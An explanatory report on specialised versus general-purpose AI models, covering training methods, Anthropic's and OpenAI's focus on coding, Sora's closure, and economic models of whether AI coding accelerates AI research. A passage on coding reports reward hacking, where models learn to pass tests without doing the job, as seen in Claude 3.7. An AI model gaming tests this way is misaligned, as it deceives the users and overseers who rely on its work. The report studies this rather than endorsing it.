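# Specialised and general-purpose AI models: what each can do and what risks each carries

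## What makes an AI model specialised or general-purpose?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program that learns to do something from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A general-purpose model has learned from broad data and can do many different tasks. For example, the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can draft a contract, repair software and explain a tax rule. A specialised model's training, inputs or outputs concentrate on one domain or medium. Some specialised models do a single job, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein.

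Specialisation is a matter of degree, and developers choose how far to specialise a model. Data, computing power and staff time are limited, so a company that devotes more of them to code has less for medicine or music. How developers divide these resources affects what the model does well, how people might misuse it, and how hard it is to control and test. People discussing the subject can easily misunderstand each other from the start, because "specialised" can mean a model trained only on DNA or a chatbot with extra training in programming.

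### How a model learns

Most current models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple arithmetic units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a parameter or weight, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. An algorithm then changes the parameters to make the true next token more probable, as *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) sets out. The procedure also works on data other than language. In the DNA model Evo 2, a token is a single nucleotide, one of the four chemical letters of the genetic code, according to *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, an announcement by Arc Institute, the research organisation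 that led the model's development. The kind of data a model takes in or produces, such as text, images, audio, video or DNA sequences, is called its modality.

Training happens in stages. The first, and usually the broadest, is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of data. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and what it does well. It needs less computing power but a great deal of human labour. One common technique is fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. For example, a developer might train a general-purpose model further on radiological images. The existing model is then the base model of the specialised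 one.

Another technique, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has the model attempt tasks while a program checks whether each attempt succeeded. It suits mathematics and code, where a checker can compare an answer with the known solution or run the software. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term, replaced the usual scoring model, trained on human preferences, with such a checker. Training then pushes up the average value of

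v(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the task, y is the model's answer and v is the checker's score. KL measures how far the model's answers differ from those of the model that training started from, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The first term pushes the model towards tasks with checkable answers, and the second keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. In the Tulu 3 experiments, the method raised scores on targeted tests such as GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, without lowering performance on other tasks.

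The boundary between pre-training and fine-tuning is partly a matter of labelling. If a developer trains a model in three steps, calling the first two pre-training and the last one fine-tuning "is simply a choice", according to the glossary in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023). So "specialised from the start" and "specialised afterwards" can describe rather similar models, and it helps to ask how much data of each kind the developer used and in what order.

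Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A rule of thumb gives a good estimate from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × T

N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens that the model processes. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the rule to models that use every parameter to process every token. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N is the number used per token. Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and processed 36 trillion tokens. *ÜberWeb* (2026) puts this at about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in its table of open models.

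A specialised model can be large, as even a rough estimate of Evo 2's training compute shows. The larger version of this DNA model has 40 billion parameters, and its training corpus exceeds 9.3 trillion tokens, according to *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026). One pass over that corpus would take about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same rule, slightly more than for Qwen3-8B. The estimate is rough because the rule is meant for standard language models, and a nucleotide carries much less information than a piece of a word.

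### Four ways of being narrow

A model can be narrow in the data it learned from, in the media it accepts or produces, in the skills its developer emphasised in post-training, or in the uses its provider permits. Narrowness in one of these ways implies little about the others.

Evo 2 is trained on a narrow kind of data but has a wide range of uses within genomics. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model that learned from DNA, so it cannot write a recipe or a legal opinion. Its developers aimed for general ability over performance on any one task, and biologists can use it for problems that range from single molecules to whole genomes.

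An image generator such as Midjourney v7 can depict almost any subject, but it produces only pictures. A language model that handles only text is also limited to one medium, yet it may still be able to answer some questions about most fields. For that reason, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) did not require a model to handle several modalities to count as general-purpose.

Narrowness of skill is harder to see from outside because it is usually a matter of degree. Training emphasis is the extra data, computing power and effort that the developer of a general-purpose model gives to one domain. A model with a heavy emphasis on code will still be able to discuss the French Revolution.

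Two very similar models can have different permitted uses. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the two are very similar underneath, according to *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, an article in the technology newsletter Understanding AI. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to organisations it had selected, an example of trusted access, in which a developer releases a model only to users it has vetted. It released Fable 5 to the public, with a detection system that tries to catch dangerous requests, such as those for help with hacking or designing a biological weapon, and sends them to the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8. Testing Fable 5 with such requests would therefore reveal the restrictions but very little about what the model itself can do.

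Claude models are general in some respects and specialised in others. Anthropic's *Vision* documents that the current models accept images as input. They do not generate photographs or illustrations, but their skill at code partly makes up for this. Anthropic's *Can Claude produce images?* explains that Claude can build diagrams and charts using HTML and SVG, two text formats that a web browser displays as visuals. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) advertises that model for "coding and everyday professional work" and leads with comparisons of reasoning, tool use, coding and knowledge work. The announcement gives no breakdown of training effort by subject, so the emphasis on code is an inference from what the company advertises and where its models have improved fastest. Understanding AI found Fable 5 a big step forward in coding, while its geometric reasoning about images remained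 on a par with that of young children.

A product that seems general-purpose can also contain specialised models. OpenAI's developer documentation describes language models that read images and separate GPT Image models that create them. When a user asks for a picture, the language model can call an image model as a tool, so the user sees one versatile assistant even though two models did the work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, meaning a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Claims about breadth should make the same distinction, because a developer can broaden a system without broadening any model in it.

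### A scale of examples

AlphaFold is near the narrow end of the range. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) presents a version that predicts how a protein folds from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, judged it the first practical way to get accurate shapes for the vast majority of proteins from their sequences alone. Evo 2 is somewhat broader because people can put one kind of data to many uses. Both are biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genes or genomes.

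A biology model made from a general-purpose one is broader still, because it can keep much of its base model's language ability. The nearest example is the life-science model described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), although OpenAI does not name the base model. A general-purpose model with a coding emphasis, such as Claude Sonnet 5, is broader than that. Models that also produce images and sound are at the broad end of the range, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, was an early example.

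| Model | Learned from | Takes in | Produces | Main emphasis | Open to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold (2021) | Protein sequences and known structures | Amino-acid sequences | Protein shapes | One scientific task | Anyone |
| Evo 2 | DNA from across the tree of life | DNA | DNA and predictions about it | Genomics in general | Anyone |
| GPT‑Rosalind | Not disclosed | Text, including biological sequences | Text, including biological sequences | Life-science research | Vetted organisations |
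| Claude Sonnet 5 | Broad data | Text and images | Text, including code | Coding and professional work | The public |
| GPT-4o | Broad data | Text, images and sound | Text, images and sound | General assistance | The public |

Experts disagree about where on such a scale "general-purpose" begins. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts Evo 2 and AlphaFold 3, a later AlphaFold that covers more kinds of molecules, on the general-purpose side because such models are adaptable. A model trained to predict protein structure can also help to predict how proteins interact, or to design the small ring-shaped molecules known as cyclic peptides. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria, describes an older scheme by Morris and colleagues that has only two levels of breadth, with protein structure prediction as a standard example of the narrow level. The disagreement is more about the label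 than the facts. Every use on the Safety Report's list concerns molecules, so "specialised, with many uses inside its domain" describes Evo 2 better than either label alone.

Two levels of generality are too few. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose objection *Defining AI Agents* also reports, proposed five, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered, with the highest covering all human cognitive tasks. Another option is to count uses. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) leans towards calling a system specialised if it offers outside users a small, well-specified number of services, however complex its workings. The paper acknowledges that the count depends on how uses are described. A translation system looks narrow if its use is described as "translation", but broad if its uses are described by area, such as "social media". If uses are counted by area, a routine for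 converting data into a standard text format would count as more general than most AI, because so much software relies on it. The EU AI Act's phrase "significant generality", quoted in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), also leaves open how much generality is enough.

Measuring abilities directly avoids the problem of naming uses. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, reading and writing, visual processing and long-term memory storage. They weighted each at 10%, with 100% representing a well-educated adult. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The scores on each ability make up a model's capability profile, which matters more here than the total. GPT-5 earned the full 10 points each for mathematics and for reading and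 writing, 4 for visual processing and none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore describe current AI as narrower than an educated person, though far smarter on some specific tasks. GPT-5 is still clearly general compared with AlphaFold. The equal weights are a choice, and a buyer who needs a model only for software would set them differently.

### From single tasks to general models and back

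Until recently, all AI in practical use was narrow. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) explains that people typically had to reprogram or reconfigure a system after even a small change in its setting or task. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at the board game Go in March 2016, could play only Go. Language models trained on broad text then began to overtake systems built for particular language tasks. Google had fine-tuned its general-purpose model PaLM, at considerable expense, into the medical model Med-PaLM 2. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) reports that GPT-4, with carefully designed prompts and no extra medical training, beat Med-PaLM 2 by a wide margin on medical questions. Medical training could still be useful, since the two systems had different base models and GPT-4 might have gained from such training too.

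Specialised versions have since returned, often built on strong general-purpose models. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning system specialised for mathematics, solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist, and so did an unreleased OpenAI model. GPT‑Rosalind, which is specialised for the life sciences, followed in April 2026.

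## Why do some developers concentrate on coding and text?

Companies that concentrate on coding and text still build general-purpose models, but specialise through what they emphasise in training and the products they sell. They put most of their chips and staff time into language models that write software and do office work, and little into generating video. Anthropic has long worked this way. OpenAI moved towards this approach in 2026, when it closed its video app Sora. Google, Meta and xAI have continued to work on a wider range of media.

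### Scarce chips and opportunity cost

AI developers need the same specialised chips to train models, run experiments and answer users' requests. All the leading companies are short of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, ThePrint reported, and still had to ration it. The company ranks two products above all others, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems for its users. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that he expected to have too little computing power even for those two.

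During a shortage like this, a product can make a profit and still be a poor use of chips. Its opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative the company gives up. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips free for one day, or 24,000 chip-hours. Each chip-hour costs $2 to run. A coding assistant brings in $6 per chip-hour and a video app brings in $3.

| Use of the 24,000 chip-hours (invented figures) | Revenue | Running cost | Profit |
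|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | $144,000 | $48,000 | $96,000 |
| Video app | $72,000 | $48,000 | $24,000 |

The video app makes money, but a company that chooses it makes $72,000 less profit that day than it could have. But if coding customers want only 15,000 chip-hours, the other 9,000 would stand idle, and running the video app on them would add $9,000 of profit. So the argument for cutting video depends on unmet demand for the more profitable product, which is the situation Brockman described. The example also ignores anything the company learns from making video and any customers that video draws to its other products.

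*Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) cites leaked financial forecasts that allow this ratio to be compared across whole companies. Anthropic expected to earn 2.1 times as much revenue per dollar of computing cost as OpenAI expected to earn up to 2028. Both companies prepared their forecasts for investors, before OpenAI narrowed its product range, and the comparison doesn't separate coding from their other products.

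### What makes code attractive?

Businesses pay well for coding tools, and small differences in quality can decide which one they buy. Kahn found that most would pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks. The design-software company Figma had built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, but it chose Claude for a product that turns typed instructions into working apps because Claude's code was better. According to figures the two companies gave investors in 2025, Anthropic had $3.1 billion in revenue from its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, compared with $2.9 billion for OpenAI, although OpenAI was a much larger company at the time.

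Anthropic's annual run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, then rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion the following spring, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*, a reprinted New York Times report. By August it had passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to figures from TIME magazine in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). These totals cover everything Anthropic sells, so they don't show how much of the growth came from code. They don't show profit either. When Kahn wrote, Anthropic was on course to spend $2.8 billion more cash in 2025 than it took in.

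Code also suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a computer can check a program by running it. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI started with maths and programming problems because they have a "perfect verifier", whereas a poem is much harder to grade. Video is similarly hard to grade, since no simple test can establish whether a scene is convincing or funny.

Tests are an imperfect check on everyday software, because they cover only the behaviour their authors thought to check, and a model can learn to pass them without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (2025), an analysis in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, reports that it caused Claude 3.7's users a lot of trouble. Anthropic's own measurements showed a large improvement in Claude 4. Code's advantage may also shrink, because developers can now have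 an AI grader score more open-ended work against a list of criteria.

Automatic checks are not enough; AI companies also need feedback from people who use the tools every day. Brockman said OpenAI's models had the best results in programming competitions but had never been exposed to the messy code that real companies maintain. He admitted that OpenAI had fallen behind on this. Around mid-2025, it assigned a team to find the gaps and build training environments closer to a programmer's working day, including interruptions. AI companies also employ many programmers, who quickly notice when a coding tool fails. According to Kahn, Claude drafted about 90% of Anthropic's code in late 2025, and human developers checked and edited it. A better coding model might therefore speed up the company's own research, which gives it another reason to concentrate on code.

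Images and video also bring legal and moderation problems. CNN (2026) reported that copyright holders objected to Sora soon after its launch and that critics said it contributed to misinformation. Users also made unauthorised videos of public figures, which drew complaints from celebrities' estates, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. But text carries legal risks too. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books, and OpenAI faces lawsuits from families who say their relatives harmed themselves after long conversations with ChatGPT. A company that avoids video therefore avoids only some of these problems.

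### How OpenAI narrowed its range

OpenAI launched a wide range of products in 2025, including Sora, the Atlas web browser and shopping features for ChatGPT, and was also developing a hardware device. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the approach to "betting on a series of startups", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. In December, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on independent tests, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT.

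*OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times article reprinted by the Irish Times in February 2026, described the internal drawbacks of concentrating on language models. It drew on interviews with ten current and former employees. Researchers at OpenAI apply to senior executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said those working outside language models were often refused credits or given too few to test their ideas properly. The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left in January after seven years. He had wanted to study how models could keep learning from new data without losing what they had already learned, and people close to him said the leadership had refused his requests for more computing power and staff.

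Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account, saying that long-term, foundational research still took most of the company's computing power and investment. Both accounts could be true, because research on language models can be foundational and Chen did not break down the total by type of model.

In March, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's product business, told a company-wide meeting, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." She wanted OpenAI to concentrate on productivity, especially for businesses, and called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call". According to The Decoder, OpenAI also moved computing power between teams at short notice. *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’* (Rumage, 2026) reports a related complaint that such projects had fragmented the company. At the time, OpenAI reportedly still planned to move video generation into ChatGPT.

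On 24 March OpenAI abandoned that plan as well, announcing that it would close the Sora app, website and API and that ChatGPT would not offer video generation. Sora had reached the top of Apple's App Store after its launch in September 2025, but by January downloads had fallen by 45%, Axios reported. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but the closure ended that agreement before any money changed hands. According to a later notice on *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI's launch page for the latest version, the product was unavailable from 26 April. ThePrint reported that OpenAI moved Sora's computing power to Codex, its coding agent.

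OpenAI said it closed Sora because it had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs. Axios suggested that OpenAI also wanted to remove a source of copyright and safety problems before offering shares to the public. The timing fits, but OpenAI kept its image generator, which can also copy a cartoon character or a famous face. Legal risk may have made the decision easier without determining which products OpenAI kept.

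Brockman's technical explanation accounts for that line better. He described Sora as a separate "branch of the tech tree" from the GPT language models and placed it with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture or video appears. ChatGPT's image generation and speech run on the GPT architecture. They use different data, but engineers can share most of the underlying technology, so improving one product can help the others. OpenAI was therefore concentrating on one technology more than on text as a medium, and Brockman accepted that it might miss something as a result.

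OpenAI's later products fit this account. It released new versions of its image generator in September and November. According to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026), users were creating 4 billion images a week, and the November version, Images 2.6, could draw a series of frames that loop into a short animation. OpenAI had returned to animation on a small scale without reviving its video model. The Sora researchers stayed on to work on world simulation, in which a model learns to predict how physical scenes develop, and OpenAI wants to use this in robotics.

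OpenAI also had a financial reason for its new priorities. According to DT Next, Altman, Simo and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, reviewed the company's projects and chose to invest in Codex because they could sell coding tools to businesses. They were also building advertising into ChatGPT, so OpenAI had not given up on consumers.

In August, OpenAI's leaders gave their account of the change to Heath (2026) for *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*, a report in TIME. eWeek noted that Altman acknowledged "missteps" in product direction and said the company had also fallen behind in pre-training. Taking on too much was therefore only part of the problem. OpenAI had since combined the product and computing teams for Codex and ChatGPT, and in July its revenue from businesses passed its revenue from consumers for the first time. eWeek also pointed out that OpenAI's work was still broad, and included its own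 chips, consumer devices and humanoid robots.

Sora may return under another company. *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports, based on a single unnamed source, that in October OpenAI was discussing access to the model with a film-making startup co-founded by Bill Peebles, Sora's former research lead. If the deal went ahead, the startup could customise Sora heavily and sell software based on it, and OpenAI would not have to run its own video product.

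### Anthropic's earlier choice

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Kahn that the company began with no idea how it would make money. He now defends its focus on business by pointing to incentives. Companies that serve consumers tend to sell advertising, he argues, which rewards them for making products addictive and leads to "AI slop" and chatbots designed as "AI girlfriends". He doesn't object to such products in principle but doubts that the incentives lead to good versions of them. Business customers, in his view, value trust and reliability, which Anthropic's safety research also aims to improve.

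Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, described to Kahn a narrower test for products aimed at particular professions. The company would build one only if it helped to solve a hard problem in general-purpose intelligence or sped up progress towards more powerful AI. Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, met the test because it could help to write future models. Claude for Financial Services met it because accurate financial models require many steps of reasoning. Anthropic also had less computing power to divide among projects. Its president, Daniela Amodei, called it "a minor player, comparatively" in this respect and credited its results to efficient use of what it had.

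Within coding, Anthropic chose practical work over contests. Interconnects quotes a description of its reinforcement-learning team for code as "singularly focused on solving SWE" (software engineering), with no interest in competition maths or the hardest programming puzzles. Practical software engineering is close to the area where Brockman later admitted that OpenAI's models fell short.

The reasons for leaving out image and video generation are less clear. The Decoder, an outside publication, describes the omission as deliberate, but none of the executives addressed it directly in their remarks to Kahn. Dario Amodei's comment about "AI slop" comes closest, but it concerns apps that compete for attention, and a business might want pictures for other purposes, such as a product catalogue. One inference is that scarce computing power and Krieger's test together explain the choice, since an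 image generator would use many chips and do little to help build the next model.

Although its developer concentrated on code, Claude is also used for other work. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, found Claude better at handling spreadsheets and presentations and switched to it for those tasks. The drug company Novo Nordisk told Kahn that a system built around Claude had cut the time needed to compile clinical trial reports from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes. That is the customer's own estimate, but it suggests why a company might start with code and still expect a wider market. Like coding, much office work involves handling files, following long instructions and using software tools.

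Observers disagreed about how successful this strategy could be. Interconnects judged in May 2025 that coding was good business for Anthropic but that the company had a much lower ceiling than OpenAI or Google. The August 2026 revenue figures contradict the comparison with OpenAI. After Sora closed, eWeek's *OpenAI Cleaned House and Threw Out Sora, Disney, and More* concluded that Anthropic's bet had been right. Anthropic's sales are stronger evidence for that than Sora's closure, because a video app can fail through poor design or fading novelty.

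Anthropic's position also depends on customers continuing to pay high prices. Kahn noted that rival models were much cheaper and that Chinese companies had released powerful coding models for free. Rob Thomas, IBM's commercial chief, said that IBM's coding tool needed Claude for quality but would probably have missed its price target if it had used only Claude.

### Why others keep building image and video models

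Google and xAI "forged ahead" with video while OpenAI cut it, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*. Google, Meta and xAI, unlike Anthropic, have ties to services where people already watch and share pictures and video. Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and xAI shares an owner with the social network X. Their generators therefore don't have to attract an audience from nothing, as Sora had to.

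An established service can also change the result in the invented example. Suppose the video app earned only $3 per chip-hour directly but kept people on a video site long enough to bring in another $5 from advertising. It would then earn $8 per chip-hour, more than the coding assistant. Interconnects described Meta in 2025 as building models to serve its own platforms. That fits this reasoning, but it is an analyst's interpretation, not a motive Meta gave.

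Robotics provides a different reason to work on video. A robot has to anticipate what will happen when it pushes a cup or opens a door, and video contains many examples of objects moving and colliding. OpenAI made this argument when it launched Sora 2, calling video systems with better world simulation "critical" for training models that deeply understand the physical world. It later closed the app but kept the research, which showed that it still valued video for this purpose. Its remaining disagreement with Google and xAI is largely over whether to offer video as a product now.

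Supporters of broad models can also argue that perception is part of general intelligence, as it is in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. By that definition, a company that worked only on text and code would leave out a large part of general intelligence. But understanding pictures and making them are different skills, and a developer can work on perception without selling a picture generator, as Anthropic does with Claude. Whether training on several media makes a model better at language is a separate question, and the answer affects how much a developer gives up by building broader models.

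Google has the strongest results among the companies with a broad range. CNN noted its recent advances in video generation, and Gemini 3 beat the Claude models of the time on some coding and reasoning tasks. Anthropic regained the lead on most rankings within weeks by releasing Claude Opus 4.5, according to Kahn. Google's example shows that a company can work on video and still compete in coding. Smaller companies may not be able to do both, because Google designs its own AI chips and has enough of them to supply Anthropic with up to a million.

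The results of Meta and xAI are harder to interpret. Interconnects wrote in the same 2025 analysis that Meta could become ChatGPT's most significant competitor but would first have to solve serious organisational problems. It predicted that xAI's Grok would serve a niche of customers who wanted looser content rules. Neither judgement isolates the effect of working in many media, since management, money and access to customers could each explain the companies' results just as well.

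## What bottlenecks does a bet on coding assume?

A developer can put off work on video, robotics or biology and still hope to lead in those fields later. If a model that is good at programming speeds up the company's own research, the missing skills may arrive sooner than they would have through direct work on them. Mike Krieger's test for new products at Anthropic, which favoured anything that brought more powerful AI closer, follows similar reasoning. The argument has four premises:

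1. A shortage of skilled labour holds back AI research.
2. Much of that labour is coding.
3. Models can supply it.
4. Faster research will then produce the skills that the company postponed.

Better coding models will help much less if research is really waiting for chips, good judgement or data.

In the boldest version of the argument, AI improves the methods for building AI, the improved AI does the next round of research, and so on. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites it as projecting that this process will lead to superintelligence by 2027. A company can be right to concentrate on coding even if progress is less dramatic, as long as research speeds up enough to make up for the delay to everything else.

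### How far can faster coding speed up research?

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain to a whole job when one part of it becomes faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that the part originally took, and s is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose a research project takes ten days, four for coding and six for everything else, such as choosing what to test, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If coding becomes ten times faster, it takes 0.4 days and the project takes 6.4. The project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56. Even with instant coding it would take six days, so the speed-up cannot exceed a factor of about 1.67.

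A speed-up of that size might only just make up for the delay. Suppose a leading video model needs three years of research, and the company spends one year on coding first. At 1.56 times the old speed, the video research takes 1.92 years, so the model arrives after 2.92 years in total, one month early. With a speed-up of 1.5, it would arrive after the same three years, and with 1.2 it would arrive six months late.

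Once coding is fast, automating other research work helps more than making coding even faster. A model that can only code soon reaches Amdahl's limit, so making coding a hundred times faster instead of ten raises the overall speed-up only from 1.56 to 1.66. If the model could do both coding and half of the remaining work ten times faster, the overall speed-up would be 1/(0.3 + 0.07), or 2.7. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this difference into its model of AI research, where greater efficiency gets more research work out of each chip and greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

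The 40% in this example is an assumption. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, divides research and development (R&D) at a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each task. Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt, and the ratings don't measure how many hours coding takes. The share can also change. Researchers who can produce code quickly might write tools that do some of the analysis, which would reduce the work in the other six days.

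### Can more labour make up for too few chips?

Labour is only part of what AI research costs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and another estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing power in 2024, leaving 10% for final training runs. If AI supplied far more programmers but no more chips, the effect on research would depend on whether extra thought can replace extra experiments.

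Economists describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity production function. Whitfill and Wu use this one:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is computing power for research, L is cognitive labour from people or AI, and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and researchers with more time can use fewer chips by choosing experiments carefully or learning from small ones. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and good ideas accumulate untested until chips are available.

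To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies responded by buying much more of it per employee, labour and computing power are probably easy to substitute for each other. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

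Whitfill and Wu then tried a different assumption, that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, and that those experiments use more computing power as the models grow. When they counted these frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

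Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, gives an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, as a comparison from outside AI. The table applies these values to a company that gets ten times as much cognitive labour but no more chips, with γ set at 0.6 for illustration. At σ = 0.5, the function gives exactly the same result as the Amdahl example.

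| σ | Source of the value | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, counting computing power | 3.7 times | None |
| 1 | Border between substitutes and complements | 2.5 times | None |
| 0.7 | US manufacturing | 2.0 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.5 | Equivalent to Amdahl's law | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 0 | Close to Whitfill and Wu's estimate for frontier experiments | No gain | No gain |

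Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is reliable enough to choose a row by. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just on the complements side of the border, when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

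The same uncertainty affects predictions of runaway progress. Whitfill and Wu describe improvement in algorithms, the methods used to build and run AI, by

Ȧ = θ · A^φ · F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, Ȧ is how fast it improves and θ is a constant. The exponent φ captures whether past progress makes the next improvement easier or harder to find, and λ accounts for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel. If the stock of chips is fixed and σ is below 1, F has a ceiling, and explosive growth requires φ above 1. That would mean a constant number of human researchers could also produce explosive growth, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If σ is instead above 1, explosive growth requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, which is possible given earlier estimates.

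Erdil and Barnett think that complements are more likely. Of the fields they compared, AI had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This fits the idea that experiments drive progress, although they concede that it can't show how far labour could replace experiments. Chips may also limit what a company gains from ideas it already has. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that improvements in algorithms have brought most of their gains in very large models, so a company that found better algorithms might still have to wait for more chips before it could benefit from them.

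### What happens when programmers get AI tools?

Records from ordinary software companies offer a test of whether models can supply coding labour, because they show what the same people produced before and after they began using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose technology chief set a goal of doubling output within a year, starting in June 2025. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

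By the end, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier output and with coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same month. This gave a lower figure of 1.46 times, which is their main estimate. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing with use. The pull requests also became larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

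The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the most motivated people may account for some of the gain. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that those methods understate a benefit that grows over time. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and the researchers regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

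Writing more code doesn't always produce more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 2.8 times as many batches of changes but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

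Demirer and colleagues attribute this decline to the human work at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and that work at 0.25, which makes them strong complements. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but their total use in the first three months didn't. The study's data leave out most of the software that companies build for internal use, so it may understate the benefit.

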